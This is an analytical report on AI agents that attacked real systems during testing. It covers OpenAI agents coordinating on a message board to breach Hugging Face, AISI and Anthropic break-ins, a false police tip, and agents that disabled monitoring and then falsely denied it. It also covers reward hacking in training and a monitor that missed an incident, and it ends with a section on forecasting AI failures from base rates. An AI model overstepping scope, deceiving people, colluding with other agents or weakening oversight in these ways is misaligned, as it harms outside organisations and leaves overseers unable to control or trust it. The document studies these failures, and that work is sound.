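### Why it happened

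OpenAI attributes the incident to a combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents, which it calls "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". It also found that the way it had trained the models contributed.

Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks that OpenAI used, 198 had never been correctly solved by any model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. On average, each unsolved task came up about 47 times as often as a solved one. This strongly suggests that hopeless tasks drove agents to the board, although part of the difference may arise because an agent that solves its task stops early and has less time to turn to the board. The exact number of impossible tasks is unknown. The test's creators estimate 30% to 40%, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's 22% unless some models passed by using a flaw other than the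 intended one.

Persistence made this worse. OpenAI found that the more reasoning it allowed an agent to do, the more likely the agent was to end up on the board. One would expect this even if agents never became more reckless as they went on. If an agent has a 1% chance each hour of finding the board, its chance of having found it is about 10% after ten hours and 52% after three days, and many of the agents ran for several days.

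The shared store then let every agent use what any one of them discovered. In another invented example, 1,000 agents each have a 0.1% chance of finding a useful flaw. If they work separately, on average one of them will end up knowing about it. If they share what they find, there is a 63% chance that all of them will. The agents also ran experiments that would have been pointless for an agent working alone, such as submitting their work in a way that risked failure so that others could learn how the scorer behaved.

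Outside experts also blamed the test environment. In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Stephen Casper of Harvard said that the environment appeared to be neither well sandboxed nor well monitored. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, called the testing normal but thought that OpenAI should probably have cut the environment off from the rest of the world. Both spoke the day after the disclosure, when they had few details, but OpenAI's report largely supports their criticisms.

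The most far-reaching explanation is that OpenAI had trained the research model while the first message board and the unauthorised internet access were available, so the model had opportunities to learn that they were useful. When OpenAI reviewed its training records, it found that agents had increasingly probed off-limits parts of their environment. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

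Some of this behaviour had earned rewards. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It got into the place where the original was stored, copied it, and received a good score. In another, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the website had no way to set the time. The agent gave itself full control of the machine and changed the time directly.

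These cases closely match the argument from reward hacking. But a trend within a training run does not prove that the rewards caused it, and the evidence comes only from OpenAI, because the independent investigation did not cover the training.

Reward hacking also does not easily explain why the agents were so generous to each other. Wijk and colleagues did not notice agents taking others' discoveries and offering little in return, as a system that cared only about its own score would. Several agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the group. One of them still had a very large budget left and agreed after others urged it to go ahead. OpenAI believes that the models learned to cooperate through an official tool during legitimate training, then began cooperating in situations where nobody had authorised it. That is plausible, but no one has tested it by training a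 similar model without the tool.

OpenAI also points out that its products have protections that these test runs lacked. In preliminary experiments, using the software and standing instructions from its products reduced the models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100-fold. This is reassuring for customers, but less so for a company that runs tests on this scale, because even if 700 attackers became seven, one of them could still find exposed credentials. OpenAI has since announced changes to its isolation, monitoring, training and incident response.

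### Did the agents "go rogue"?

News coverage immediately used the word "rogue". *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) attributed the word to OpenAI, but the statement the article quotes from chief executive Sam Altman refers only to "a significant security incident". The programmer Simon Willison used the milder description "accidental cyberattack" in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026).

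Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, rejected the word "rogue" when Stokel-Walker asked about it. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," Woodward said, adding that the system's way out was to cheat. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was fair if it meant behaviour far beyond what OpenAI had intended, but not if it meant the model had developed malicious goals of its own. He also doubted that the system had simply done as it was told, since hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to complete the task.

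Woodward made these comments five weeks before the detailed reports came out, and the evidence in those reports favours Hobbhahn's view. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often wrote in their chains of thought that the attack was out of scope. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged this but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

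A few agents held back. One refused to join because it considered the activity malicious. Another asked the board whether to email a researcher for access to some data, using an email account on a system that agents had already broken into. A third agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the agent that had asked complied. But such scruples rarely changed what the agents did. A search of all the transcripts found that between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none tried.

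The investigators checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for signs that an agent knew it was out of scope, so they cannot say how many of the 700 attackers knew. A model's notes may also leave out some of what produced its behaviour. Still, several agents correctly described the limits of their task and then crossed them, so a misunderstanding of the instructions does not explain the attack.

This incident clearly meets the definition of a rogue AI system, which does not require malice. Woodward is right that there is no sign of rebellion or malice, as the agents were trying to pass a test. METR's narrower term, rogue deployment, fits less well because OpenAI had started every one of these agents itself. However, OpenAI had not permitted them to organise as a group, and the people in charge did not know that they had.

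### Limits of the investigation

Fortune (2026) reported in July, soon after the disclosure, that AI executives were demanding details from OpenAI, and that the company had promised a technical report but had not given a date. OpenAI brought in outside researchers voluntarily and set the terms of their involvement.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They could examine the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything they saw dated from 7 July or later. This excluded the events during training in May, the break-in at OpenAI itself on 19 July, and the company's handling of the incident. They could not run the research model, which OpenAI had locked away. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, and allowed them only 30 direct quotations from the models' chains of thought. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their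 conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. They took no payment, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

The investigators' picture changed considerably as they received more data. OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit, which gave them about 285 transcripts. OpenAI later estimated that these covered only about 30% of the agents' activity in the attack. On the third visit the investigators received more transcripts, which brought the total to about 1,300. To check how complete this set was, they picked 100 messages from the board at random. They traced 93 to the exact action that had posted them and six more to a likely author, so their account of the board between 7 and 13 July probably isn't missing much.

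Most of the transcripts were extremely long, so the investigators had to delegate reading them to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These analysis agents produced more than a thousand pages and made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was deceptive. The investigators noticed no deliberate lying by the analysis agents but are not confident that they would have detected it. These problems probably have little effect on the counts of agents and messages, because simple text searches can produce or check most of them. They are much more likely to affect claims about motives, deception and how well the attacking agents coordinated.

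Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, credited OpenAI with inviting respected researchers. But they objected that the company which had built the model and let it escape could also choose who investigated and what they saw. Three people had six days to work through more than a million entries from the board. Jackson and Ford report that Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI. Cotra argued that the public should not have to depend on companies volunteering to share data, and warned that another jump in scale like this one could be very dangerous.

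The investigators are more positive about OpenAI's conduct. They describe its staff as forthcoming, and OpenAI twice invited them back to fill gaps they had pointed out. But they also admit that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but investigators who depend on the goodwill of the company they are investigating have a reason to go easy on it.

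State governments may be able to demand more. The week the reports came out, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena about the incident, and Axios reported that attorneys general in other states had asked the company to preserve its internal documents.

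## Other cases of AI agents acting against real systems

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July was the first of several. It prompted Anthropic to check its own logs (Willison, 2026), and on 30 July Anthropic reported three break-ins by its Claude models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a case on 4 August, and Meta and Google later confirmed others. The best-documented cases involved a handful of agents rather than hundreds, which makes it easier to see what each agent's task was, what it did, and what it seems to have believed.

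### The AI Security Institute's exercise

The institute was comparing two simulated networks that it uses to test hacking ability. In 122 runs, it gave agents built on seven models a challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents in ten of those runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5, used in 43 runs, took 17 of the actions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, used in 35, took the other two, both in one run.

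Most of the 19 cases were part of one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent to get malicious code into a public software project. The agent invented several online identities to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people. Other activity resembled the message boards at OpenAI. An agent left public notes inviting other agents on the same challenge to cooperate, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

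AISI found no real-world harm, but said the agents nearly succeeded in several cases. The code failed because a maintainer rejected it. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. No technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

The institute's general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers on the morning of 28 July, up to three days after the behaviour began. The institute had no monitoring designed to watch this test as it ran.

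The agents were trying to complete their task, and the institute lists several reasons they did it this way. It had left internet access on, and it had not told them to leave outsiders alone because it was not clear that models trained to behave well needed that instruction. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also made the challenge appear to have no legitimate solution. Those runs resemble the impossible tasks in OpenAI's test, but the mistake can't be the whole explanation, because agents in other runs overstepped even though they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly.

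### Four break-ins by Claude models

Anthropic's first account was *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* added a fourth incident and a much longer analysis. All four happened in exercises built by the same outside partner, in which an agent had to retrieve a flag from a fictional target. According to the prompts, the agent had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) traced the misconfiguration to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner. The prompts also didn't specify which systems were in scope. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the filters that block hacking in released products.

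Mythos 5 reached the real internet within about 30 actions. It set out to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, to get its fictional target to install it. The agent spent well over a thousand actions getting an account and publishing the package. Fifteen outside systems then installed it, all of them probably scanners that security companies use to check new packages. One scanner leaked its company's credentials, and the agent used them to get into that company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

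In one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a particular user of a fictional company's chat application. After about 1,800 unsuccessful actions against the intended target, it searched beyond it and found a real company with a nearly identical name. There it downloaded user records, read private data and deleted an account. The same company was attacked in four runs of the exercise.

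The third, an unreleased research model, was working on its exercise as intended until the test automatically shut down its target after 24 hours. The model searched for the missing machine and ended up on the public internet. Virtualization Review (2026) reported that it scanned roughly 9,000 targets. It broke into several systems unrelated to the exercise and stopped after recognising the name of a real company, more than 450 actions after its first break-in.

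The fourth incident, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The agent accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software prevented it from quitting. It tried to quit seven more times, and between attempts it broke into an outside organisation's machine, collected credentials, changed settings and read one person's personal information. The session ended only when the agent used up its budget.

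Each run lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so there was time to intervene, but Anthropic found none of the break-ins until it went looking for them. Its first search covered about 141,000 runs and missed the January case, which staff found in August while gathering records for METR. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that this scan flagged, about 2%, and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

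### Unintended actions on ordinary tasks

In September, Anthropic thought such behaviour was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to conduct a cyberattack. A month later, it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which includes cases from tasks unrelated to hacking. Anthropic considers these cases significantly less severe than the earlier ones, with "minimal real-world impact". But they weaken its September assessment, because they show that an agent can overstep without being told to attack anything.

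In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, was told to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, in which the model claimed to recall someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. The model's instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general.

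Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude submitted it, and told the police in October. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026), the police then found the tip in their records, marked as spam and never forwarded. The police called the delay unacceptable.

In other cases, agents got around obstacles. Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a university's online tool that it needed for a scientific analysis, so it exploited a flaw and ran commands on the university's server. During a statistics project by an Anthropic researcher, Mythos 5 queried a state agency's database without paying the required fee. Some of the other websites involved belonged to federal and local government bodies.

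Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. A Korean developers' forum summarised the company's explanation in *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026). Anthropic thinks clearer limits in the task descriptions might have prevented some of the failures, but notes that people give agents ambiguous tasks every day. The second point matters more, because nobody can rewrite every customer's prompts the way a test designer can rewrite a test prompt.

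### Google, Meta and OpenAI's other cases

Much less is public about the remaining company cases. Bot Mutiny summarises a report by The Verge that Google's Gemini model guessed its way into the websites of three real companies during a security test in May. Google said the model stopped each time. Google disclosed the episode only after the Wall Street Journal approached the company in September. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) reported a similar breach by a Meta model.

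In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor and the incident as "completely unacceptable".

OpenAI has also begun publishing a list of cases in which its agents misbehaved. It disclosed six in September, and by 16 October the list had grown to 19, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). A few days later, ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) covered two more, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said it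 had no satisfying explanation.

### The ROME agent

The oldest case here is ROME, the Alibaba agent that mined cryptocurrency during its training. Unlike in the other cases, nobody had given the agent a hacking exercise or sent it to use websites. Besides the mining, *Let It Flow* mentions attempts to reach the company's internal network and an unauthorised connection to an outside computer. Alerts about this activity recurred at irregular intervals over multiple training runs.

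The team describes the damage as diverted computing power, higher costs, and legal and reputational risk, but its account gives no dates or sums. It also doesn't describe the agent's reasoning, so readers can't tell whether the agent had any idea that mining was forbidden or what it expected to do with the proceeds.

### How the cases compare

The table covers the cases with the most detailed accounts.

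| Case | Developer's hacking filters | Internet access | What the agent seems to have believed | Time until noticed | Known damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI exercise | Off | Intended | Mixed evidence | Up to 3 days | No real-world harm found |
| Mythos 5 | Off | Accidental | Said that everything was simulated | Up to about 3 months | Package on 15 systems, one company's database entered |
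| Opus 4.7 | Off | Accidental | Target was real but part of the exercise | Up to about 3 months | User data taken, an account deleted |
| Research model | Off | Accidental | Internet was a replica, until it recognised a real company | Up to about 3 months | Several outside systems entered, files taken |
| Early Opus 4.6 | Off | Accidental | Target was part of the exercise | About 7 months | Credentials taken, settings changed, one person's data read |
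| Haiku 4.5 | Not reported | Intended | Probably that it was writing example content | 72 days | False tip, marked as spam |
| ROME | Not reported | Wider than intended | Unknown | Not reported | Computing power and money |

More damaging incidents weren't always noticed sooner. The institute noticed its agents within days because they set off a general security alarm, while the Claude break-ins did more damage and went unnoticed for months. Two of the cases happened on internet connections that the testers had provided on purpose, so such incidents don't require accidental internet access.

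The table also shows that belief in a simulation does not explain every case. Only Mythos 5 and the research model said they were in one. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway, and the early version of Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as simulated.

### Mistaken beliefs and knowing violations

An agent that attacks a real company might mistakenly think that the company is simulated or has agreed to take part, or it might know that the attack is forbidden. Clear instructions can correct a mistake but may do little to stop an agent that understands the limits and carries on. The agents that attacked Hugging Face often wrote that they were out of scope, but the Claude cases are harder to classify.

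Anthropic investigated by replaying parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, because if a belief is driving an action, changing the belief should change the action.

Opus 4.7's behaviour is consistent with a sincere but mistaken belief that it had permission. When the researchers interrupted it with questions, it said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it was authorised. In unaltered replays, it acted against the company's website in about 69% of cases. Adding a record that proved the company was real made almost no difference (67%). A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut the figure to 23%, most of which was harmless reading, and a prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. The mistake was still careless, since the model raised the question of authorisation in only 1.5% of replays and, whenever the researchers pressed it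 on who had given permission, conceded that it had none.

Mythos 5 did much worse on the same kind of test. When it was given stronger evidence that the internet was real, at the point where it committed to the malicious package, it acknowledged this possibility more often, with the share of replays rising from about 11% to 88%. It still went ahead about 45% of the time, roughly as often as before. It refrained from publishing the package by its original route only when told outright that it had reached a live machine on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated place to publish in 22% of replays.

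The model had reasons for its stated belief. Its operators had told it that it had no internet access. According to Virtualization Review, it also didn't recognise the authorities that certified its secure connections, and it took the system date of 2026 as a sign of a staged environment. But when the researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence on its own, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had described 1% of the evidence as real and 72% as simulated, and had ignored the question for the rest.

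This comparison is slightly unfair, because the fresh copies were asked directly while the original was busy with something else. That could explain the silences but not the 72%. If both sets of figures cover the same evidence, the original must have labeled at least 51% of it "simulated" where a fresh copy would say "real".

Anthropic calls this biased reasoning and did not find that the model knew it was misleading anyone. A hint that it did know comes from tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model referred to a simulation, the tools' output described a real environment. These tools can produce false descriptions, so Anthropic rightly treats the result as weak evidence.

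Another experiment suggests that the model acted largely out of momentum. A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns since. The model had a convenient belief and no inclination to check it, so "mistaken" seems too generous a word, though the evidence doesn't establish that it acted knowingly.

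The research model did check. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, reached the wrong answer, and stopped once it recognised a real company. That looks like the behaviour of a system that made an honest mistake, but when the researchers replayed the moment of recognition, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each stretch of ten actions gave it a fresh 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have an even chance of stopping within about 120 actions:

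1 − 0.945¹² ≈ 0.49

But if a model tends to stick to its decision to continue, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which description is more accurate. In a more encouraging test, the researchers offered the model a way to quit without penalty just after its target disappeared, and it accepted within four turns every time.

Less can be said about the other cases. AISI describes the evidence on what its agents believed as mixed. The agent that edited its public posts evidently expected someone to object, but it may have thought the objector was part of the exercise. The agents that got around a fee or a broken link had met a visible restriction, so their behavior may have been closer to a knowing violation than "persistence" suggests. Haiku 4.5 broke no explicit instruction, but any competent person would have known not to send invented evidence to a murder inquiry.

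### What case reports cannot show

Most of these facts come from the organisations responsible for the agents, which chose what to publish and how to describe it. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations in its October cases, partly at their request, which makes the cases hard for others to check.

First explanations of incidents have proved unreliable even when no one meant to mislead. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, in which models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. Six weeks later it said that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models had written. By then the first version had spread. An entry in the OECD's public incident database, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), is marked as AI-generated and attributes the break-ins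 to a malfunction caused by misconfigured test environments. Counts of causes based on such a database may therefore reflect only what companies said in press releases.

Companies can also gain from looking dangerous, because a model that can break into a company must be capable. In Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, the analyst Chirag Mehta mocked Anthropic's disclosure as a boast that it was better than OpenAI. The suspicion is reasonable about tone and timing, but it doesn't make the events doubtful. Philadelphia's police found the false tip in their own records, and GitHub, the website where AISI's agents targeted a software project, confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its rules. The opposite incentive, to keep quiet about embarrassing failures, is harder to check for, but Google's months of silence suggest it exists.

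The cases are not independent either. All four Claude break-ins came from exercises by one partner, as The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models that reached the* also points out. Four runs attacked a single company for the same reason. The break-ins are therefore better evidence about one badly isolated set of tests than about four separate models.

Most of the detailed reports also come from deliberately permissive tests, in which developers switch off safeguards and tell a model to hack something. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that AISI had provided the internet access on purpose. Such conditions make harmful actions more likely than they would be in a product. When Anthropic simulated an exercise with no legitimate solution, a situation most users don't set up, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about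 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing, but this doesn't show that ordinary use is safe, because it is unclear who would have noticed. Companies keep full records of their tests and can search them afterwards, while a small business that runs an agent may keep no useful records and would have little reason to publish a failure. Replit's agent deleted a customer's database during ordinary use, and the incident became known because the customer complained publicly.

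Even a thorough search for these incidents can miss some. Anthropic's largest search relied on Claude to judge the flagged transcripts. In a separate check, an automated monitor that read models' reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's notes led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

Outside investigators could settle some of this. Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide access to its transcripts and staff, initially for eight weeks. AISI also intends to work with METR on an independent review. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight organisation, welcomed Anthropic's October disclosure but told TechCrunch that it "underscores the need for independent, credible, third-party verification".

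## Forecasting from past failures

To forecast from past failures, a forecaster first chooses a class of events, such as worms that cause about $10 billion of damage, and counts them. The forecaster then measures exposure, which is the number of years, test runs or sessions of use in which such an event could have happened. Dividing the count by the exposure gives a rate, which the forecaster adjusts for whatever has changed since.

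The arithmetic is easy. Most of the disagreement is about which events to count, over what period, and how to adjust the result.

### The base rate of very costly worms

Suppose we count NotPetya, in 2017, as the only worm to have caused about $10 billion of damage. There were 38 years from 1988, the year of the Morris worm, through 2025, so the simple frequency is 1 in 38, or 2.6% a year. Simple frequencies are unreliable when events are this rare. In 2016, the same method would have given a probability of zero for 2017, the year NotPetya struck.

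A common remedy is a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace:

probability of an event next year = (events + 1) / (years + 2)

The rule assumes that every yearly probability from 0 to 100% was equally plausible before anyone looked at the record, and that the true probability stays the same from year to year. For NotPetya, it gives a yearly probability of 2/40, or 5%. The table shows the results when the forecaster makes different choices.

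| What the forecaster counts | Events | Years | Estimate for next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion worms, 1988 to 2025 | 1 | 38 | 5% |
| $10 billion worms, 2017 to 2025 | 1 | 9 | 18% |
| $10 billion worms, 2018 to 2025 | 0 | 8 | 10% |
| Rogue AI systems causing $10 billion of damage, 2023 to 2025 | 0 | 3 | 20% |

The first two rows describe the same worm, but the second estimate is more than three times the first. If the forecaster lowers the estimate slightly after each year without such a worm, as the rule requires, the chance of at least one in a decade is 37% with the long period and 76% with the short one.

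The short period looks suspicious because it begins with the event it counts, and moving its start by one year cuts the estimate from 18% to 10%. But in the early years of the long period, a very costly failure was hardly possible. The internet had roughly 60,000 computers in 1988, so even a worm that infected all of them would have caused about $1 billion of damage at NotPetya's cost of about $17,000 per infection.

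A single event is too little evidence for a precise estimate of the yearly probability. Under Laplace's assumptions, the long period is compatible with yearly probabilities from about 0.6% to 13%, and the short one with 2.5% to 45%. The damage estimates add more uncertainty. If the highest estimate for the SoBig worm of 2003 were right, it would count as a second event since 1988, and the estimated yearly probability would be 7.5%.

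The rule is not much use for estimating the risk in the last row. No rogue AI system has caused damage on that scale, but the rule still gives 20% because three years is too short a record to move it far from its starting assumption. Starting the record in 1988 would lower the estimate to 2.5%, but only by counting decades when no AI system could have caused such damage.

The historical rate also has to be adjusted for changes since then. Of the 17 worms in the main catalogue of costly ones, 13 appeared before 2005, so the rate seems to have fallen by about three quarters. A forecaster might halve the 5% because computers now install patches automatically, then multiply it by four because AI finds software flaws faster, and arrive at 10%. Both factors would be guesses, and together they would affect the answer as much as the 38 years of history did. The result would also cover only worms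 that people release on purpose, not software that starts spreading without being told to.

### An incident rate from tests

Test runs are a better measure of exposure than years because the number of runs is known. In the UK AI Security Institute's exercise, agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 runs (8.2%). A standard formula for small samples gives a 95% interval of about 4.5% to 14.4%. Roughly, true rates outside that range would be hard to reconcile with the result.

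The interval assumes that all the runs had the same chance of going wrong and that no run affected another. Neither assumption held, because the models behaved very differently from one another and, according to AISI, some agents reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind.

| Model | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
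| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models | 0 of 44 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

The overall rate therefore depends on how many runs the institute gave each model. If it had divided the runs equally among the seven models, and each model's rate had been the same as in the table, the overall rate would have been about 3.4%.

Applying the 8.2% to ordinary use would be a bigger mistake. At that rate, a company whose staff started 1,000 agent sessions a day would have about 82 such incidents daily, and even a careless company would probably notice them. The institute deliberately made its test permissive, and few customers run agents under such conditions. There is also a selection effect, because this exercise became famous for what went wrong in it. AISI runs many evaluations and was still auditing the earlier ones when it published its report, so the 122 runs are not a random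 sample even of its own tests.

Anthropic's figures show how much the rate depends on the denominator. Anthropic first searched 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. That rate is roughly 1,900 times lower than the institute's. Anthropic then found a seventh run and widened the search to 481 million transcripts. Seven in 481 million is about one in 69 million.

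The second search found a much lower rate because of what was searched and counted, not because Claude had become thousands of times safer. It included huge numbers of transcripts from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, in which a break-in was never likely. Anthropic was also looking only for unauthorised access to real systems, while the institute included attempts to deceive people. The most useful rate for Anthropic would be per hacking exercise in which the internet was open by mistake. If most of the runs it searched were properly isolated, that rate would be far higher than one in 23,500.

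A careful forecaster would estimate a separate incident rate for each kind of use, multiply each rate by the amount of that use, and add up the results. Nobody has measured the rate for ordinary use, and the total can depend heavily on it. Suppose, hypothetically, that there are 1,000 permissive tests a year with an incident rate of 8%, and 10 million ordinary sessions with a rate of one in a million. The tests would produce 80 incidents and ordinary use would produce 10. If the rate in ordinary use were instead one in 10,000, it would produce 1,000 incidents, far more than the tests.

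### A timeline of failures from 2016

In *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) made an early attempt to forecast future AI failures from past ones. They listed 16 failures between 1959 and 2016, said the timeline had "an exponential trend", and predicted that failures would become more frequent and more serious as AI became more capable.

Ten of the 16 entries are from 2015 and 2016, and there are none between 1983 and 2010. This pattern could reflect rapid growth in failures, or it could result from how the list was made. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker thank their Facebook and Twitter contacts for supplying examples, and people remember recent news better than old news. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker also did not fit a curve to the data or estimate how many AI systems were in use each year.

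A subtler problem is that they left out failures due to hacking or other deliberate causes, and included only the first occurrence of each kind of failure. Their list therefore measures how many new kinds of failure people have noticed, but can't show whether failures are becoming more frequent.

The entries are also hard to compare. A Go program losing one game counts as much as a fatal self-driving car crash. The list includes a factory robot that killed a man, although the paper had just excluded accidents with industrial robots as a different kind of problem. None of the 16 entries involves an AI system damaging a computer network. The most relevant entry is an early example of reward hacking from 1982, in which software designed to make discoveries found a way to cheat instead.

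Yampolskiy and Spellchecker derive a general rule from the list that an AI designed to do something will eventually fail to do it. They use it to predict, for example, that AI doctors will misdiagnose some patients in ways a real doctor would not, and that joke-generating software will sometimes fail to be funny. They similarly say of security, "If your security system has not failed, just wait longer." These predictions are probably true, but they can't be proven wrong because they include no dates or rates.

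The broad direction of the forecast has held up well. AI failures became more serious, and by 2026 they included agents breaking into real companies. But a reader in 2016 could not have told from the paper whether that would take two years or fifty.

The paper also contains a good argument against relying on its own method. It claims that the failure of a superintelligent system could be so destructive that nobody would get a second chance. If so, no record could contain such an event, and we could estimate its probability from a count of smaller failures only if we knew how small and large failures were related. Even readers who doubt the premise can accept that base rates are least informative about the worst cases.

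### A "super-forecast" from 2022

In *Super-forecasting the 'technological singularity' risks from artificial intelligence* (2022), Radanliev, De Roure and colleagues tried to forecast cyber risks more directly, including risks from AI itself. The "technological singularity" is a hypothetical point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and technological change runs out of control. Radanliev and colleagues treat it as more or less inevitable and consider how to reduce the danger.

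Its evidence had three parts. The first was a short literature review, which used three academic search engines and produced a table of five qualitative works on AI and security. The second was a survey of data sources that could help measure cyber risk, such as collections of malware, search engines for internet-connected devices, and reports from tools that scan for software flaws. The third was Google Trends, which measures how often people search for a term. In February 2021, "cybersecurity" scored 73 on its scale of 0 to 100, "AI" scored 61 and "cyber risk" scored 3.

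The survey of data sources is sensible, and the paper is right that a shortage of data on probabilities holds the field back. But Radanliev and colleagues only list the sources and do not use them to calculate how often anything happens. The search scores show what people were curious about, and no forecast in the paper depends on them.

The forecasts themselves fall into three groups.

| Subject | What the paper forecast |
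|---|---|
| AI in defence | More use of AI to manage remote devices, recognise attacks and run IT operations, partly because of home working and a shortage of experts |
| AI in attacks | Attackers will study defensive AI and attack it automatically, corrupt or steal its training data, and create false alarms to hide real attacks |
| Why defences will fail | Academics train on old data and companies use old algorithms, defenders share less than attackers do, privacy rules bind only one side, and small firms cannot afford good tools |

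Several of these forecasts look accurate today. Attackers use AI to automate their work. A December 2026 entry in the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a public database run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, describes hackers using AI agents against US government agencies and infrastructure. The forecast about corrupted training data, which security researchers call data poisoning, also identified a real problem. It was less bold than it may seem, though, because the paper's table of existing AI uses already includes tools for poisoning machine-learning systems.

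Almost all the forecasts are about people using AI against other people. On AI systems that act independently, the paper mainly proposes seven defensive algorithms.

| Algorithm | Intended purpose |
|---|---|
| A1 | Learn from public information to predict and prevent automated attacks |
| A2 | Recognise corrupted training data that looks legitimate |
| A3 | Map future risks, including how a hostile AI system might study a target, and detect attacks in real time |
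| A4 | Make it harder to gather information about a target on a large scale |
| A5 | Learn how attackers process large amounts of public data quickly |
| A6 | Identify hostile techniques and bots cheaply, using existing software libraries |
| A7 | Group and classify data with other standard tools |

The paper says what each algorithm should do and which software packages it could use, but not how it would tell a hostile system from a harmless one. Radanliev and colleagues wrote no code for the algorithms, so they had nothing to test. They also suggest teaching A4 to write its own improved algorithms. That would make the defence a self-improving AI system, the kind of system it is meant to guard against, and they don't discuss who would check the improvements.

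The paper ends by supposing that future superintelligent systems might disagree with each other, as intelligent people do, and that humanity's best strategy would then be to form coalitions with the like-minded ones. This assumes that people could tell which systems were like-minded. A more useful idea is the paper's starting principle that nobody can secure every system, so engineers should design networks to keep working after an intruder, human or machine, has got into part of them.

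The title borrows a term from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose forecasting tournaments identified superforecasters by their results. Participants gave probabilities for events that would clearly either happen or not happen by a set date, and the organisers scored them afterwards. A common measure is the Brier score:

score = (p − o)²

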